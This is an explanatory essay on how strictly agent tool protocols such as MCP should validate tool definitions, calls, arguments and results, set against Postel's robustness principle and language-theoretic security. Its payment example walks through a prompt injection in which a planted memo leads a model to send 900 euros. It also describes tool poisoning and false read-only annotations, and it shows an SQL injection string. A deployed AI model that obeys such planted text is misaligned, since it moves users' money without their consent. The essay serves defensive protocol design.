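# Should agent tool protocols be liberal or strict in what they accept?

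## How an agent calls a tool, and where input is accepted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text, so to look up a bank balance or move money, it writes a request for a tool (a function that another program offers). The software around the model runs that function and returns the result. A tool protocol is a shared set of rules for how programs announce their tools and how requests and results are formatted.

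Every protocol also needs a policy for messages that break its rules. A strict receiver rejects them, while a liberal one guesses what the sender meant and acts on the guess. If a payment service expects the number 10 but receives the text "ten", a strict service refuses the payment, while a liberal one converts the word and pays, which is probably what the sender wanted. Internet engineers argued over these policies for decades, mostly with ordinary programs in mind at both ends. An agent puts a language model at one end, and the model will interpret almost any text in some way.

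The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a tool protocol that the US National Security Agency describes as the de facto standard (*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2026). David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began it in the summer of 2024, and the AI company Anthropic released it as open source that November. Since December 2025 it has been a project of the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation. Its developer kits were downloaded more than 700 million times in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026). Versions of the specification are named by date. The current version is 28 July 2026, and the next is planned for 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

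MCP has three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. The server is a program that offers tools. The client is the part of the host that handles the connection to one server. A server may run on the user's own machine or remotely over the internet, and its author may be unknown to everyone else involved. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that the scanning service Censys could detect more than 21,000 MCP endpoints on the public internet by May 2026.

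### One payment, start to finish

Suppose a bank runs an MCP server with a tool for sending money. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with a tool definition:

```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Send money from the user's account. Check with the user before sending more than 1000.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
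      "amount":    { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
      "currency":  { "type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "USD"] },
      "recipient": { "type": "string", "description": "Account number (IBAN)" },
      "memo":      { "type": "string", "maxLength": 140 }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "currency", "recipient"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text format for data. Curly braces enclose pairs of names and values, square brackets enclose lists, and quotation marks indicate text, so the number `10` and the text `"10"` are different values. The `inputSchema` is a JSON Schema, which is itself written in JSON and defines which fields and values other JSON data may contain. A validator, an ordinary program, checks whether the data matches the schema.

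Under this schema, the amount must be a number above zero and the currency must be one of three codes. The memo is optional because it is not in the `required` list. The `additionalProperties` line forbids any field that is not in the schema. Without that line, extra fields would be accepted, because JSON Schema allows them by default. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page notes that the bare schema `{"type": "object"}` accepts any object. So whoever writes a tool's schema decides much of how strict the tool is.

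The description includes an instruction to check with the user before a payment above 1,000, but no validator enforces it. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, demonstrates this gap with two versions of a bank-transfer tool, both of which require an approval code for transfers above $10,000. One version states the rule only in its descriptions, so a $12,500 transfer without a code satisfies the schema. The other puts the rule into the schema as an `if`/`then` clause, so the same transfer fails validation before it reaches the bank's ledger. (The ledger enforces the rule in both versions, so no money moves either way.) Not every rule can be moved into the schema, however. An approval code is part of the call, so a validator can check for it, but the arguments look the same whether or not the model checked with the user.

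The host now places the definition in the model's context, which is all the input the model receives when it generates text. The context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the tool definitions, and the results of earlier calls. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. Its output is also a sequence of tokens. To produce each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one.

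The user writes "Send Anna 10 euros for lunch", and Anna's account number already stands in the conversation. The model writes out the name of the tool and a set of arguments. A parser in the host, meaning code that turns text into data, finds these in the output, and the client wraps them in a message to the server:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
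    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "amount": 10,
      "currency": "EUR",
      "recipient": "DE89370400440532013000",
      "memo": "Lunch"
    }
  }
}
```

The envelope follows JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for calling functions in another program. The response repeats the request's `id` so the sender can match the two. A real request also carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a `_meta` field, which this example omits. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to reject any request that lacks them.

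The server checks the arguments, applies the bank's rules on balances and limits, moves the money and returns a result, such as the text "Sent 10.00 EUR, reference 4821". The host adds that text to the context. The model reads it and either reports to the user or makes another call.

### Four points of acceptance

On this path a reader accepts someone else's input four times.

The server's developer first writes the tool's definition. The host program can check that the schema is valid, and it passes the description to the model. The Model Context Protocol specification defines a description only as human-readable text about what the tool does, and sets no rules for its content. It recommends, but does not require, that each tool name be unique within its server and have 1 to 128 characters, drawn from ASCII letters, digits and three punctuation marks. Padilla traces several classes of vulnerability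 to the model treating the description as trusted context before it writes any arguments.

A tool definition may also include annotations, such as `readOnlyHint`, which a server uses to declare that a tool changes nothing. The declaration can be false, since a dishonest bank server could mark `send_payment` as read-only and still move the money. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Spahr-Summers wondered what use a client could make of a flag it cannot trust, and another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on tool annotations, the compromise was to treat all annotations as hints, which clients must distrust unless they trust the server. By default, a host should assume that a tool without annotations may be destructive.

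The next input is the call, which the model writes and a program called the host reads. MCP governs messages between clients and servers, so it has no rule for the text the model produces or for what the host does when that text is faulty. A host can reject malformed JSON, or it can repair it, for example by adding a missing bracket. The specification does recommend that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, so in effect a person reads the call too.

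Many developers prefer to prevent faulty calls by constrained decoding. At each step, the software that runs the model works out which tokens could still lead to a text that fits a given grammar, and blocks the rest. If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the software picks *t* from *A* with probability *p*(*t*) divided by the sum of *p* over *A*. Suppose the model has just written `"currency": "`. The software then allows only tokens that begin or complete EUR, GBP or USD, even if the model gave "euros" a higher probability. After `"amount":` it blocks quotation marks, so the model cannot write "ten". The method guarantees only the form of a call, since 1000 fits the grammar as well as 10 does. It also covers only as much of a schema as the software supports. Caldeira notes that some engines can enforce supported constraints during generation,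 but instead checks the finished arguments with a validator.

Once the host has parsed the call, the arguments reach the server, also a program, which has to decide whether to act on these particular values. The specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs but does not define how thoroughly. A server with a loose schema can validate every input against it and still let almost anything through, as Caldeira's first version did. The NSA paper calls for checks against well-defined schemas, expected ranges and the context in which the server will use the data. An individual draft at the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, gives a reason for treating all arguments as untrusted: they come from the model's reasoning, and anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence what it writes.

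Finally, the server returns the result, which may contain text from elsewhere, such as a web page or an email that the tool fetched. If the tool's definition includes an `outputSchema`, the server must return structured data that matches it, and the client should verify the match. The model then processes the result, treating any free text in it much like the rest of its context.

That opens the way to prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an outside source as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Language models cannot reliably tell the two apart, as the Model Context Protocol post explains. Suppose the bank has a second tool that lists incoming payments. A stranger sends the user one cent, with a memo requesting that the reader settle an overpayment by sending 900 euros to a certain account. When the user asks the agent to summarise the month, the memo enters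 the context as part of a result. If the model complies, it writes a `send_payment` call with a positive number, a permitted currency and a well-formed account number. The call passes every schema check on the path, and the amount is below the description's threshold of 1,000 for checking with the user. Attackers can also plant such text in a tool definition, a technique known as tool poisoning. According to Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025), this can steer a model before anyone calls the tool.

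The specification marks its absolute requirements with the word MUST and its recommendations with SHOULD. An implementer may depart from a SHOULD for a good reason. For the four points, the main rules of 28 July 2026 are these:

| Input | Writer and reader | MUST | SHOULD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Server's developer; host (program) and model | Schemas are valid JSON Schema. Clients distrust annotations from untrusted servers. Descriptions are free text. | Tool names follow the rules on length, characters and uniqueness. |
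| Call | Model; host (program) | No rule for the model's text. The client's request follows JSON-RPC 2.0. | Clients show inputs to the user and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. |
| Arguments | Model, through the client; server (program) | Servers validate all tool inputs. | Clients pass validation errors back to the model. |
| Result | Server, often with outside text; client (program) and model | Servers match any output schema and sanitize outputs. | Clients validate structured results, and check results before the model reads them. |

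The firm rules mostly concern things that a program can test. For free text, the specification includes a duty to "sanitize" outputs but doesn't define the term, and it is hard to see how it could be defined precisely for a sentence in plain English. In May 2026 the NSA complained of a "flexible and underspecified design", and the July version tightened some of it. Every result must now state its type, as the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page records, and a client must treat an unknown type as invalid. The rule for a missing type is more liberal. Older servers do not send the field, so the client must assume that a result without it is complete. A similar choice arises when a schema refers to another schema at a web address. Software must not fetch the second schema automatically, and if validation fails without it, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends rejecting the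 first schema rather than quietly treating it as permissive.

Jon Postel, an early editor of the internet's standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. A tool call has four points where a protocol can follow or reject that advice, and a language model is one of the readers at two of them. Where should a tool protocol be strict, where should it be liberal, and what are the drawbacks of each choice?

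## The robustness principle and the case against it

Postel edited the specifications of the internet's two basic protocols and put his advice in both. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries datagrams, small self-contained packets of data, between machines. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) turns them into a reliable stream. The earliest version of the advice is in the IP specification of January 1980, *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (RFC Editor, 1980). It says a program should be careful about what it sends and "liberal in its receiving behavior", which Postel explained as accepting any datagram whose meaning is clear, even if it has technical errors. The TCP specification of the same month, *DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (RFC Editor, 1980), has the famous wording: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". The revised editions of September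 1981 were firmer. Programs "must" be liberal under *Internet Protocol* (RFC Editor, 1981) and "will" follow the principle under *Transmission Control Protocol* (IETF, 1981).

Postel proposed the principle because different people would write the programs that had to work together, and they might read even a careful specification differently. Eric Allman, who developed the mail program Sendmail, writes in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011) that engineers on the Arpanet, the internet's smaller predecessor, had found it hard to make independently written programs communicate. If every sender keeps to the narrowest reading of an unclear rule and every receiver allows the widest, the receiver will probably accept whatever the sender writes.

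Later documents kept the slogan but changed its meaning. RFC 1122, the requirements for internet hosts that the IETF published in 1989, advises programmers to assume that the network is full of malevolent senders. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish standards and advice.) If a specification defines four error codes, software must not break when a fifth arrives, though it may log the event. Being liberal here means handling a strange message without breaking, which is a more modest aim than working out what the sender wanted. RFC 1122 also urges vendors to ship software that follows the standard by default, rather than software set up to accommodate other people's faulty systems. In 1996 the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that oversees the design of internet standards, told receivers to tolerate faulty input but, when in doubt, to discard it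 silently. A programmer who followed that advice might therefore drop a slightly faulty datagram that the 1980 text would have told them to process.

### Three things called liberal

Much of the later quarrel comes from using one word for three policies.

One way to be liberal is to ignore unknown extensions. The receiver skips any field or value that its version of the specification does not define and processes the rest. Allman shows the benefit with an invented protocol in which field X holds a parameter if the sender sets option A and must otherwise be zero. A tolerant receiver does not check X unless A is set. When version 2 adds an option B that also uses X, old receivers miss out on B but can still process the rest of the message. Receivers that required X to be zero would reject the new messages. An MCP client does something similar if it ignores an annotation from a later version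 and uses the rest of the tool definition.

A receiver can also accept malformed input, meaning input that breaks one of the receiver's rules but has only one sensible reading. If the bank's `send_payment` tool receives the text `"10"` where its schema requires a number, few people would doubt that the intended value is the number 10.

A more liberal server also guesses at ambiguous input. Suppose the amount arrives as `"1.050"`. A German reader would take this as one thousand and fifty euros, and an American reader as a little over one euro. A server that picks one reading may be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

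In practice, malformed input is hard to separate from ambiguous input, because each programmer decides when a meaning is "still clear". Sendmail used to accept mail whose sender address lacked a domain (the part after the @ sign) and add the local one. Allman writes that this worked in most companies but not on machines that host mail for many organisations, where the local domain was a bad guess.

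Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), would take extensions off this list. If a specification requires receivers to skip unknown fields, an unknown field is expected input, and a receiver that skips it is following the rule exactly. Allman ends his article by defending some liberality because extensions depend on it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since all three authors want old receivers to survive new fields. But Thomson and Schinazi want the specification to define in advance how receivers handle those fields, so that nobody has to rely on each receiver's leniency.

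### The case against tolerance

RFC 9413 is an IAB document, and it grew out of a draft with the blunter title "The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle". Thomson and Schinazi have no quarrel with software that survives bugs and attacks. They object to accepting input for which the specification makes no provision. Their argument and Allman's fit together as four premises:

1. Tolerated faults go unnoticed. Allman's protocol also has a field Y, reserved for later use, which senders must set to zero. A careless program never sets it, so Y contains whatever happened to be in memory. Every receiver ignores Y, so the program works and its author has no reason to look for a bug. The fault surfaces only when version 3 gives Y a meaning and receivers start to read the leftover data.

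2. Senders come to depend on the tolerance. Allman reports that many vendors took over reserved fields for purposes of their own. Something similar happened on the PDP-8, a minicomputer that did not reject certain meaningless instructions, such as one to shift left and right at once. Programmers found out what the machine did with them and used the effect, and their programs then failed on models that behaved differently.

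3. Newcomers must copy the tolerance. Thomson and Schinazi observe that protocols settle at one of two stable points. Where most receivers are strict, a faulty new program fails at once and its author fixes it. Where most are tolerant, faulty programs spread, and anyone who writes a new receiver has to put up with the same faults or lose the traffic. Engineers call the result "bug-for-bug compatible".

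4. The written specification stops describing the protocol. The real rules are now whatever the deployed programs accept, and a newcomer has to discover them by trial. Browsers accepted web pages without closing tags so widely, Allman notes, that the improper form became a de facto standard. For HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, Thomson and Schinazi report that it took significant effort to bring the specification back into line with practice.

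A developer who tolerates a fault gets a working connection today but makes work harder for people who write software later. Thomson and Schinazi think the damage is greatest in a protocol's early years, because later programs adapt to the quirks of the first ones. If they are right, MCP, which is two years old, is at the stage when tolerating faults does the most harm.

The evidence for all this consists of cases from experience, and neither work counts how often a tolerated fault became permanent or how many connections tolerance saved. One of RFC 9413's examples also shows that strictness that wrongly rejects valid messages can become entrenched. Some widely used servers for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, dropped any connection whose opening message ended in an empty extension, although the rules allowed such messages. Client developers had to learn about the bug and arrange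 their messages to avoid triggering it.

Allman also objects to tolerance on security grounds. Postel wrote for an internet whose users cooperated, but attackers can now plant data in almost anything a program reads, including database entries and replies from other services. The usual encoding for digital certificates uses only 65 characters, so any other character may be a sign of an attack, which a liberal program ignores when it skips that character. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus built a theory of secure input on objections of this kind. Tolerant programs can also repair the same message differently, which attackers exploit in a technique called request smuggling.

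### Maintenance instead of tolerance

Thomson and Schinazi argue that tolerance looks unavoidable only if one assumes that nobody can change a specification or the software already in use. Their alternative is active maintenance, in which designers, programmers and operators keep revising both. If a specification classes an input as faulty but gives no rule for handling it, a programmer who meets that input reports the gap instead of inventing a private workaround. The community then agrees on a rule, and everyone updates. For an ordinary bug, contacting the developer responsible may be enough.

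Maintenance depends on people hearing about faults, so RFC 9413 recommends what it calls "virtuous intolerance". When a receiver meets a condition the specification does not cover, it should fail visibly and send an explicit error to whoever made the mistake. This works only if enough receivers are strict that a new program soon runs into one, and if the specification clearly supports the rejection. Otherwise the community may split or accumulate workarounds.

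Deliberate strictness also shuts some people out. Some servers in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, could not handle an extension called EDNS, so other software began falling back to messages without it. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) describes how the DNS community removed this workaround on an agreed day in 2019. The removal made the extension dependable again, but it took enormous coordination and left a small number of incompatible servers unreachable for most users.

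Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that somebody can update in reasonable time. For systems that take longer to update, they accept temporary workarounds, preferably with a written plan for removing them. Even so, the IAB's approval was "broad but not unanimous", because some engineers doubted that the advice applies in every situation.

### Where tolerance works

In the internet's routing system, a strict rule proved too disruptive. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Its 2006 specification required a router to reset its session with a neighbour after a single invalid update. But routers can copy parts of updates from one another without checking them, so the neighbour may only have passed on another router's mistake. Many operators ignored the rule and responded more mildly, such as by treating only the affected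 route as withdrawn. In 2015 a revised standard adopted this practice and gave precise rules for the different errors.

Something similar happened on the web, over a longer period. HTML, the language of web pages, was officially an application of an older document standard called SGML. According to Leanpub's *Introduction* to HTML parsing, SGML had no rules for handling errors and most web pages contained errors, so authors relied on whatever repairs the browsers made. The W3C (2011), the web's standards body, conceded in a draft of HTML5 that few if any browsers had ever followed the SGML rules. It said that only validators, the programs that check pages for errors, had followed them, and that the confusion between browsers' and validators' readings of pages had "wasted decades of productivity".

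The W3C had already tried strictness with XHTML, a version of HTML that follows the rules of XML, which it published in 2000. Software that reads XML must stop at the first syntax error, so one unclosed tag could replace a whole page with an error message. Most authors avoided this by labelling their XHTML pages as ordinary HTML, which browsers went on repairing, and in 2009 the W3C gave up on the planned successor, XHTML 2. By the standards of RFC 9413, XHTML showed errors to the wrong person, because the visitor could not repair the page and its author might never hear about them.

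HTML5 still tolerates malformed markup, but it specifies how parsers must handle it. An archived W3C wiki page, *ParseErrors*, has a table for comparing how six existing parsers treated each kind of error with the behaviour HTML5 would require. The current standard, now maintained by a group called WHATWG, even covers tags that close in the wrong order, such as `<b><i></b></i>`, according to the contents list of WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*. Browsers are still allowed to stop at an error, but according to Leanpub's *The HTML parser*, none does.

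A browser that follows these rules accepts malformed input without guessing, because the specification defines one result for every faulty page. The old objection to tolerance, that each receiver improvises, no longer applies. Reaching that point took many years and required a small number of browser makers to agree on every detail.

Extensions have a different problem, because software can lose its tolerance for unknown values when nobody sends any. At the start of a TLS connection, the client lists the encryption methods and extensions it supports. The server must ignore any it does not know and choose among the rest, but a server with a bug may reject the whole message. As long as clients send only familiar values, this bug goes unnoticed, like the garbage in Allman's field Y, and it can spread to many servers before anyone introduces a new value.

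*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020, RFC 8701) proposes deliberately testing whether servers tolerate unknown values. It reserves a set of values, such as 0x0A0A and 0x1A1A, that will never have a meaning, and clients add some of them at random to their lists of supported features. A correct server ignores them, while a faulty one fails immediately, before the bug has spread. The scheme combines this liberal rule for servers with a strict one for clients, which must end the connection if a server selects a reserved value, since no server can support a feature that does not exist.

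Thomson and Pauly consider GREASE useful but superficial, because it tests only a small part of what a real extension would need, and its effectiveness outside TLS is unproven. They have more confidence in extension points that a protocol needs to function. Email, for example, relies on header fields to deliver messages, and new fields appear all the time, so a mail program that could not skip unknown ones would fail within days.

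### Do the premises hold for agents?

The case against tolerance assumes that a program behaves the same way until someone updates it, but a model may write `10` in one run and `"10"` in the next. A model can also read an error message and try again within seconds. The company that trains the model usually has no connection with the developer who maintains the tool.

In a July 2026 post, *Be Strict in What Your Tools Accept* (tianpan.co), Tian Pan argues that the ability to retry reverses Postel's advice. Rejecting a faulty TCP message achieved little because the program that sent it would not fix itself, but a model can fix its call on the next turn if the error names the field, the rule and the value received. Pan therefore wants tools to reject faulty calls and never silently convert values (coercion).

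The worry about unnoticed faults applies almost unchanged to agent tools. If the bank's server turns `"10"` into 10, the payment goes through and the log shows a success. But the model may have sent text because the tool's description is unclear or the provider has changed the model, and after the conversion nobody has a reason to look. Silently discarding bad input is no better. Pan's companion post, *Postel's Law Is a Liability at the Tool Boundary* (tianpan.co), describes a bug in LiteLLM, software that handles model calls. It dropped malformed arguments without telling the agent, and the damage spread through later requests until the whole conversation failed.

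Retries can hide faults too. Benjamin warns that if a client varies its reserved values at random on every connection, a broken server fails only some of the time, and automatic retries may hide the failure. An agent's output also varies, and its retries are also automatic. Suppose a confusing description causes one faulty call in twenty, and the model corrects each of them on the second attempt. The user notices a short delay, but the person who could rewrite the description isn't told about the fault. Strict rejection gives the model an error, but people learn about the fault only if someone counts the rejections. Pan recommends tracking rejections per thousand calls for each tool. Thomson and Pauly likewise concluded that networks that recover automatically must also report errors automatically.

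It is less clear that models come to depend on tolerance. A program with a bug repeats it until someone changes the code, but a model may not repeat its mistake on the next run. The server's reply does not change the model, but it does stay in the context. Pan argues that models imitate their own recent calls, so one accepted mistake leads to more in the same session. That is plausible, but Pan gives no measurements, and the effect should end with the session. The dependence could last longer if AI companies trained new models on records of calls that tolerant tools had accepted.

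Pan also cites Hyrum's Law, the observation that once a system has enough users, every observable behaviour will have somebody relying on it, whatever the system's makers promised. This seems to apply more to the fixed code and instructions that people write around a model than to the model itself, which can at least respond to an error.

A new bank server probably does not have to copy the tolerance of existing software, provided that a clear rejection brings back a corrected call. But if established hosts repair a model's faulty text, the same model will look less reliable in a new host that does not, and the new host's developer will be under pressure to add the same repairs. The old argument that newcomers must copy existing tolerance applies unchanged to tool definitions. A server sends the same faulty definition to every host, no model is there to correct it, and if the popular hosts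 accept it, new hosts will have to as well.

A server that accepts more than its schema allows also makes the schema a less accurate description of the tool. Tool schemas are easier to update than early internet standards were, because each tool has its own schema, its developer can change it without consulting a standards committee, and hosts receive the new version the next time they request the list of tools. Pan advises developers to generate the published schema and the validator from one source so that the two always match.

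The bank can maintain its schema but not the model. When the model corrects itself on the next turn, it fixes only that one call, and the next conversation normally starts without any memory of the error. Pan therefore goes too far in writing that this self-correction spares agent systems the problem Postel faced. The bank also cannot expect an AI company to retrain a model because of one payment tool. In RFC 9413's terms, the bank gets quick feedback without shared maintenance, so it must rely mostly on its own descriptions and error messages. The provider may also replace the model without notice, and a tool that worked well in March may start to receive faulty calls in April.

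For tool arguments, Pan's advice to reject every unknown field conflicts only slightly with Allman's warning about extensions. The bank defines which fields exist, so an unknown one probably doesn't come from a newer version of the tool. A host with an outdated definition might send a field that the bank has since removed, but it's more likely that the model invented the field. Suppose the user asks for a payment on 24 December, and the model adds a `date` field that the tool doesn't have. A server that ignores the field sends the money today. Ignoring an unknown field is safe only if the sender can do without it, and this one contained part of the instruction. The conflict is greater for MCP's own messages, because clients and servers with different versions of the protocol have to work together.

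### Two kinds of reader

Three months before Pan's post, Rajiv Pant defended Postel's advice for software that works with AI. His *Postel's Law for AI-Written Documents* (2026) describes a program that displays a daily plan, which an AI assistant writes each morning as a text file with headings. The program recognises certain sections and adds controls to them, such as a checkbox for a task or a send button for a draft message. On the first day it showed an empty list of decisions, because the assistant had used the heading "Open ask" instead of one the program recognised. It also left out three drafts under another heading.

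The program had put about 15% of the headings in Pant's older plans into a general category called "Other". Pant added roughly twenty synonyms, and the share fell to 5.6%. Sections that the program still doesn't recognise appear as ordinary text at the bottom of the page, where a person can read them. This is close to ignoring an unknown extension while passing it on, which Allman recommends for programs that forward messages. The synonyms involve some guessing, and Pant acknowledges the risk. For example, the program files the heading "No decisions needed" under decisions.

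Pan's and Pant's advice seems opposite because they are writing about different points of acceptance. Pan is concerned with the arguments of a tool call, where a server is about to act on the values it receives. Pant's plan is text that a model writes and a program displays for a person to read. If the program misfiles a section, the person can still find and understand it, but if a server misreads an amount, there is no such fallback because the money has already moved. Partial acceptance, which Pan rejects for tool calls, makes sense in a plan, where nine readable sections are better than an error message.

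Their practical advice overlaps more than the titles suggest. Pant watches the share of unrecognised headings for signs that the assistant's vocabulary has drifted, much as Pan watches the rate of rejected calls. Pant also requires strict validation for financial and security-sensitive actions. The program may recognise and display a draft message under an unusual heading, but the recipient, the exact text and the user's approval must pass a separate check before the message is sent.

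## Language-theoretic security and the complexity of input

Pan wants servers to reject faulty calls, and Pant wants a separate check before a message goes out. Both assume that a program can tell a good message from a bad one. This is easy for some formats, slow for others, and impossible for still others. Language-theoretic security, or langsec, studies how this difficulty leads to security holes. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) sets out the central argument.

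Language-theoretic security starts from the mathematical sense of "language", which is a set of strings. Every input format defines a language, the set of all valid messages. A program that reads the format has to separate the strings it will act on from the rest. The code that does this is a recognizer, even if the programmer never thought of it as one and spread it across many `if` statements.

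A recognizer that is too weak for its language will reject some valid messages or accept some invalid ones. Users complain when valid messages are rejected but rarely notice when invalid ones are accepted, so programmers probably lean towards accepting. But they write the rest of the program on the assumption that the check works, so an invalid message that gets through may put the program in a state they never planned for, where the sender has some control over what happens next.

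### Three classes of language

The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by how much they can express, and each rank needs a more powerful machine to recognise it.

A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise a regular language, however long the input is. The three currency codes in the bank's payment tool form a regular language, and so do all whole numbers written in digits. Most questions about regular languages are decidable, meaning that some program always finishes with the right answer. These include whether a string belongs to the language and whether two grammars define the same language.

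Context-free languages add nesting to any depth. Balanced brackets are the standard example: `[[][]]` belongs to the language and `[[]` does not. A recognizer must track the open brackets, and no fixed amount of memory is enough because a sender can always open one more. A stack solves this because it can grow as needed. A program can still decide whether a given string belongs to a context-free language, but no program can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether they define the same language. That question is decidable for deterministic grammars, where the recognizer never has to choose between two ways of continuing. Langsec emphasizes this boundary because beyond it there is no general way to check that two programs accept the same messages.

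A format is Turing-complete if its messages can describe any computation. Suppose a tool accepts Python scripts and should run only those that eventually finish. Checking that a script is well-formed Python is easy, but no program can decide for every script whether it will finish. For any proposed checker, someone could write a script that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, making the checker wrong. The same holds for questions such as whether a script ever deletes a file. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that no amount of testing will make a good-enough checker for such a format. A developer can still accept a smaller set of scripts that a program can check completely, which is roughly what langsec recommends.

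The bank's payment tool does well by this measure. It has four fields, none of which can hold a list or another object, so its valid arguments form a regular language. That depends on the line `"additionalProperties": false`. Without it, a call could include an unknown field containing lists nested to any depth, and the language would no longer be regular.

### What a weak recognizer lets in

Suppose the bank's server looks up a balance by pasting a name into a query in SQL, the language most databases use: `SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = 'Anna'`. If someone supplies the name `Anna' OR 'a'='a`, the condition becomes true for every row, and the database returns everyone's balance. This is called SQL injection. The query is valid SQL, but the bank's developers didn't mean to send it.

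Several research groups built filters that compare each query with a fixed-memory model of the queries an application normally sends. Sassaman and colleagues examined the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and found four constructions, including ordinary parentheses, that nest without limit and so cannot be followed by a fixed-memory filter. The evidence is partly theoretical, since the filters had done well on standard collections of attacks and the paper does not demonstrate an attack that exploits the gap. Patterson's defence, Dejector, starts from a list of known good queries and removes from the database's grammar every rule those queries do not use. A recognizer generated from the remaining rules rejects the query with the extra `OR`, because no query on the list has that shape.

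The worst outcome of weak checking is what security researchers call a weird machine. Suppose a C program sets aside memory for a 140-character message and copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. The address at which the program will continue after copying is stored nearby. A long enough message overwrites that address, so its sender decides what the program does next. Attackers first used this to run code contained in the message itself. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) recounts how they then learned to jump to fragments of the program's own code and string them together. Each fragment works like an instruction, and the message becomes a program written in those instructions. The weird machine is the accidental computer that runs this program, and a working attack proves that it exists.

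Languages such as Python check lengths automatically, which prevents this attack, but database queries and system commands pasted together from input are vulnerable in any language.

### A patch for Postel's principle

Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, turned the theory into advice. Their replacement for Postel's second clause has three lines:

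- Be definite about what you accept.
- Treat inputs as a formal language, and generate the recognizer from its grammar, with just as much computational power as that language needs.
- Treat the computational power used to handle input as a privilege, and reduce it wherever possible.

The patch is meant as a stricter reading of Postel, but it still allows some tolerance. It endorses RFC 1122's tolerance of unknown error codes, which do no harm because an error code has a fixed length and does not affect how a program reads the rest of the message. It also refers throughout to "valid or expected" inputs, so a receiver may accept a message that breaks the specification if it can recognise the message fully and neither it nor any later program will misbehave as a result. On this reading, a bank server whose grammar lists the text `"10"` as an alternative to the number 10 is definite about what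 it accepts, although Pan would object to the conversion.

Postel's test was whether a message's meaning was still clear, but Sassaman and colleagues argue that this can never be judged from one message alone. The amount `"1.050"` is clear only if the protocol makes every sender use the point in the same way. Their argument rules out silent guessing, and it means a protocol can be tolerant only if its whole language is simple and unambiguous. Allman had asked for moderation in applying Postel's principle, and they answer that moderation works only for simple formats.

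They put the limit at regular or context-free languages without length fields, which are numbers that specify how much of the message the receiver should read next. If a length field is damaged, the receiver misreads everything after it. Few real protocols meet this standard. The 2011 paper's examples of length fields include HTTP's Content-Length header, and HTTP carries MCP messages to remote servers.

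### Wider schemas for tools

In July 2026 MCP made its schemas more powerful. Until then, the protocol defined three keywords for the top level of an input schema: `type`, `properties` and `required`. Hungerford (2025) had proposed making the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema MCP's default, to end confusion over which version applied. In *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (SEP-2106), McBride and Hungerford (2026) then proposed allowing every keyword in that version. The Model Context Protocol changelog lists this expansion as a minor change.

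Tool authors can now offer alternatives with `oneOf`, state conditions with `if` and `then`, and define a structure once and refer to it with `$ref`. Results, which previously had to be objects, may now be lists or single values. McBride and Hungerford report that FastMCP, a popular Python kit for building servers, had got around the old rule by wrapping such results in an extra object. They also report a bug in which one unusual schema broke every tool on a server.

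By the second line of the patch, this is progress. A rule in the schema belongs to an explicit grammar from which a program can derive the check, as with Caldeira's approval codes, while a rule in the server's code is one more scattered `if`. But the third line counts against the change, because richer schemas need more computation to check. They are also harder to write correctly. Suppose the bank lets the model identify a recipient either by account number or by the name of a saved contact, in the style of SEP-2106's own example:

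```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "oneOf": [
    { "properties": { "iban": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["iban"] },
    { "properties": { "contact": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["contact"] }
  ]
}
```

A call with both an account number and the contact "Anna" fails, because both options match and `oneOf` permits exactly one. If the contact is also mistakenly given as the number 7, the call passes, because the second option requires text and only the first still matches. An author who notices the problem can prevent it by declaring the types of both fields once, outside the `oneOf`.

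Checking data against a schema is fast in older versions of JSON Schema. According to *JSON* (2017), the time grows in proportion to the size of the data multiplied by the size of the schema, or to the square of the data's size if the schema forbids duplicate items in a list. For the 2020-12 version, Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues (2023) found in *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* that checking is PSPACE-complete. No known method for PSPACE-complete problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

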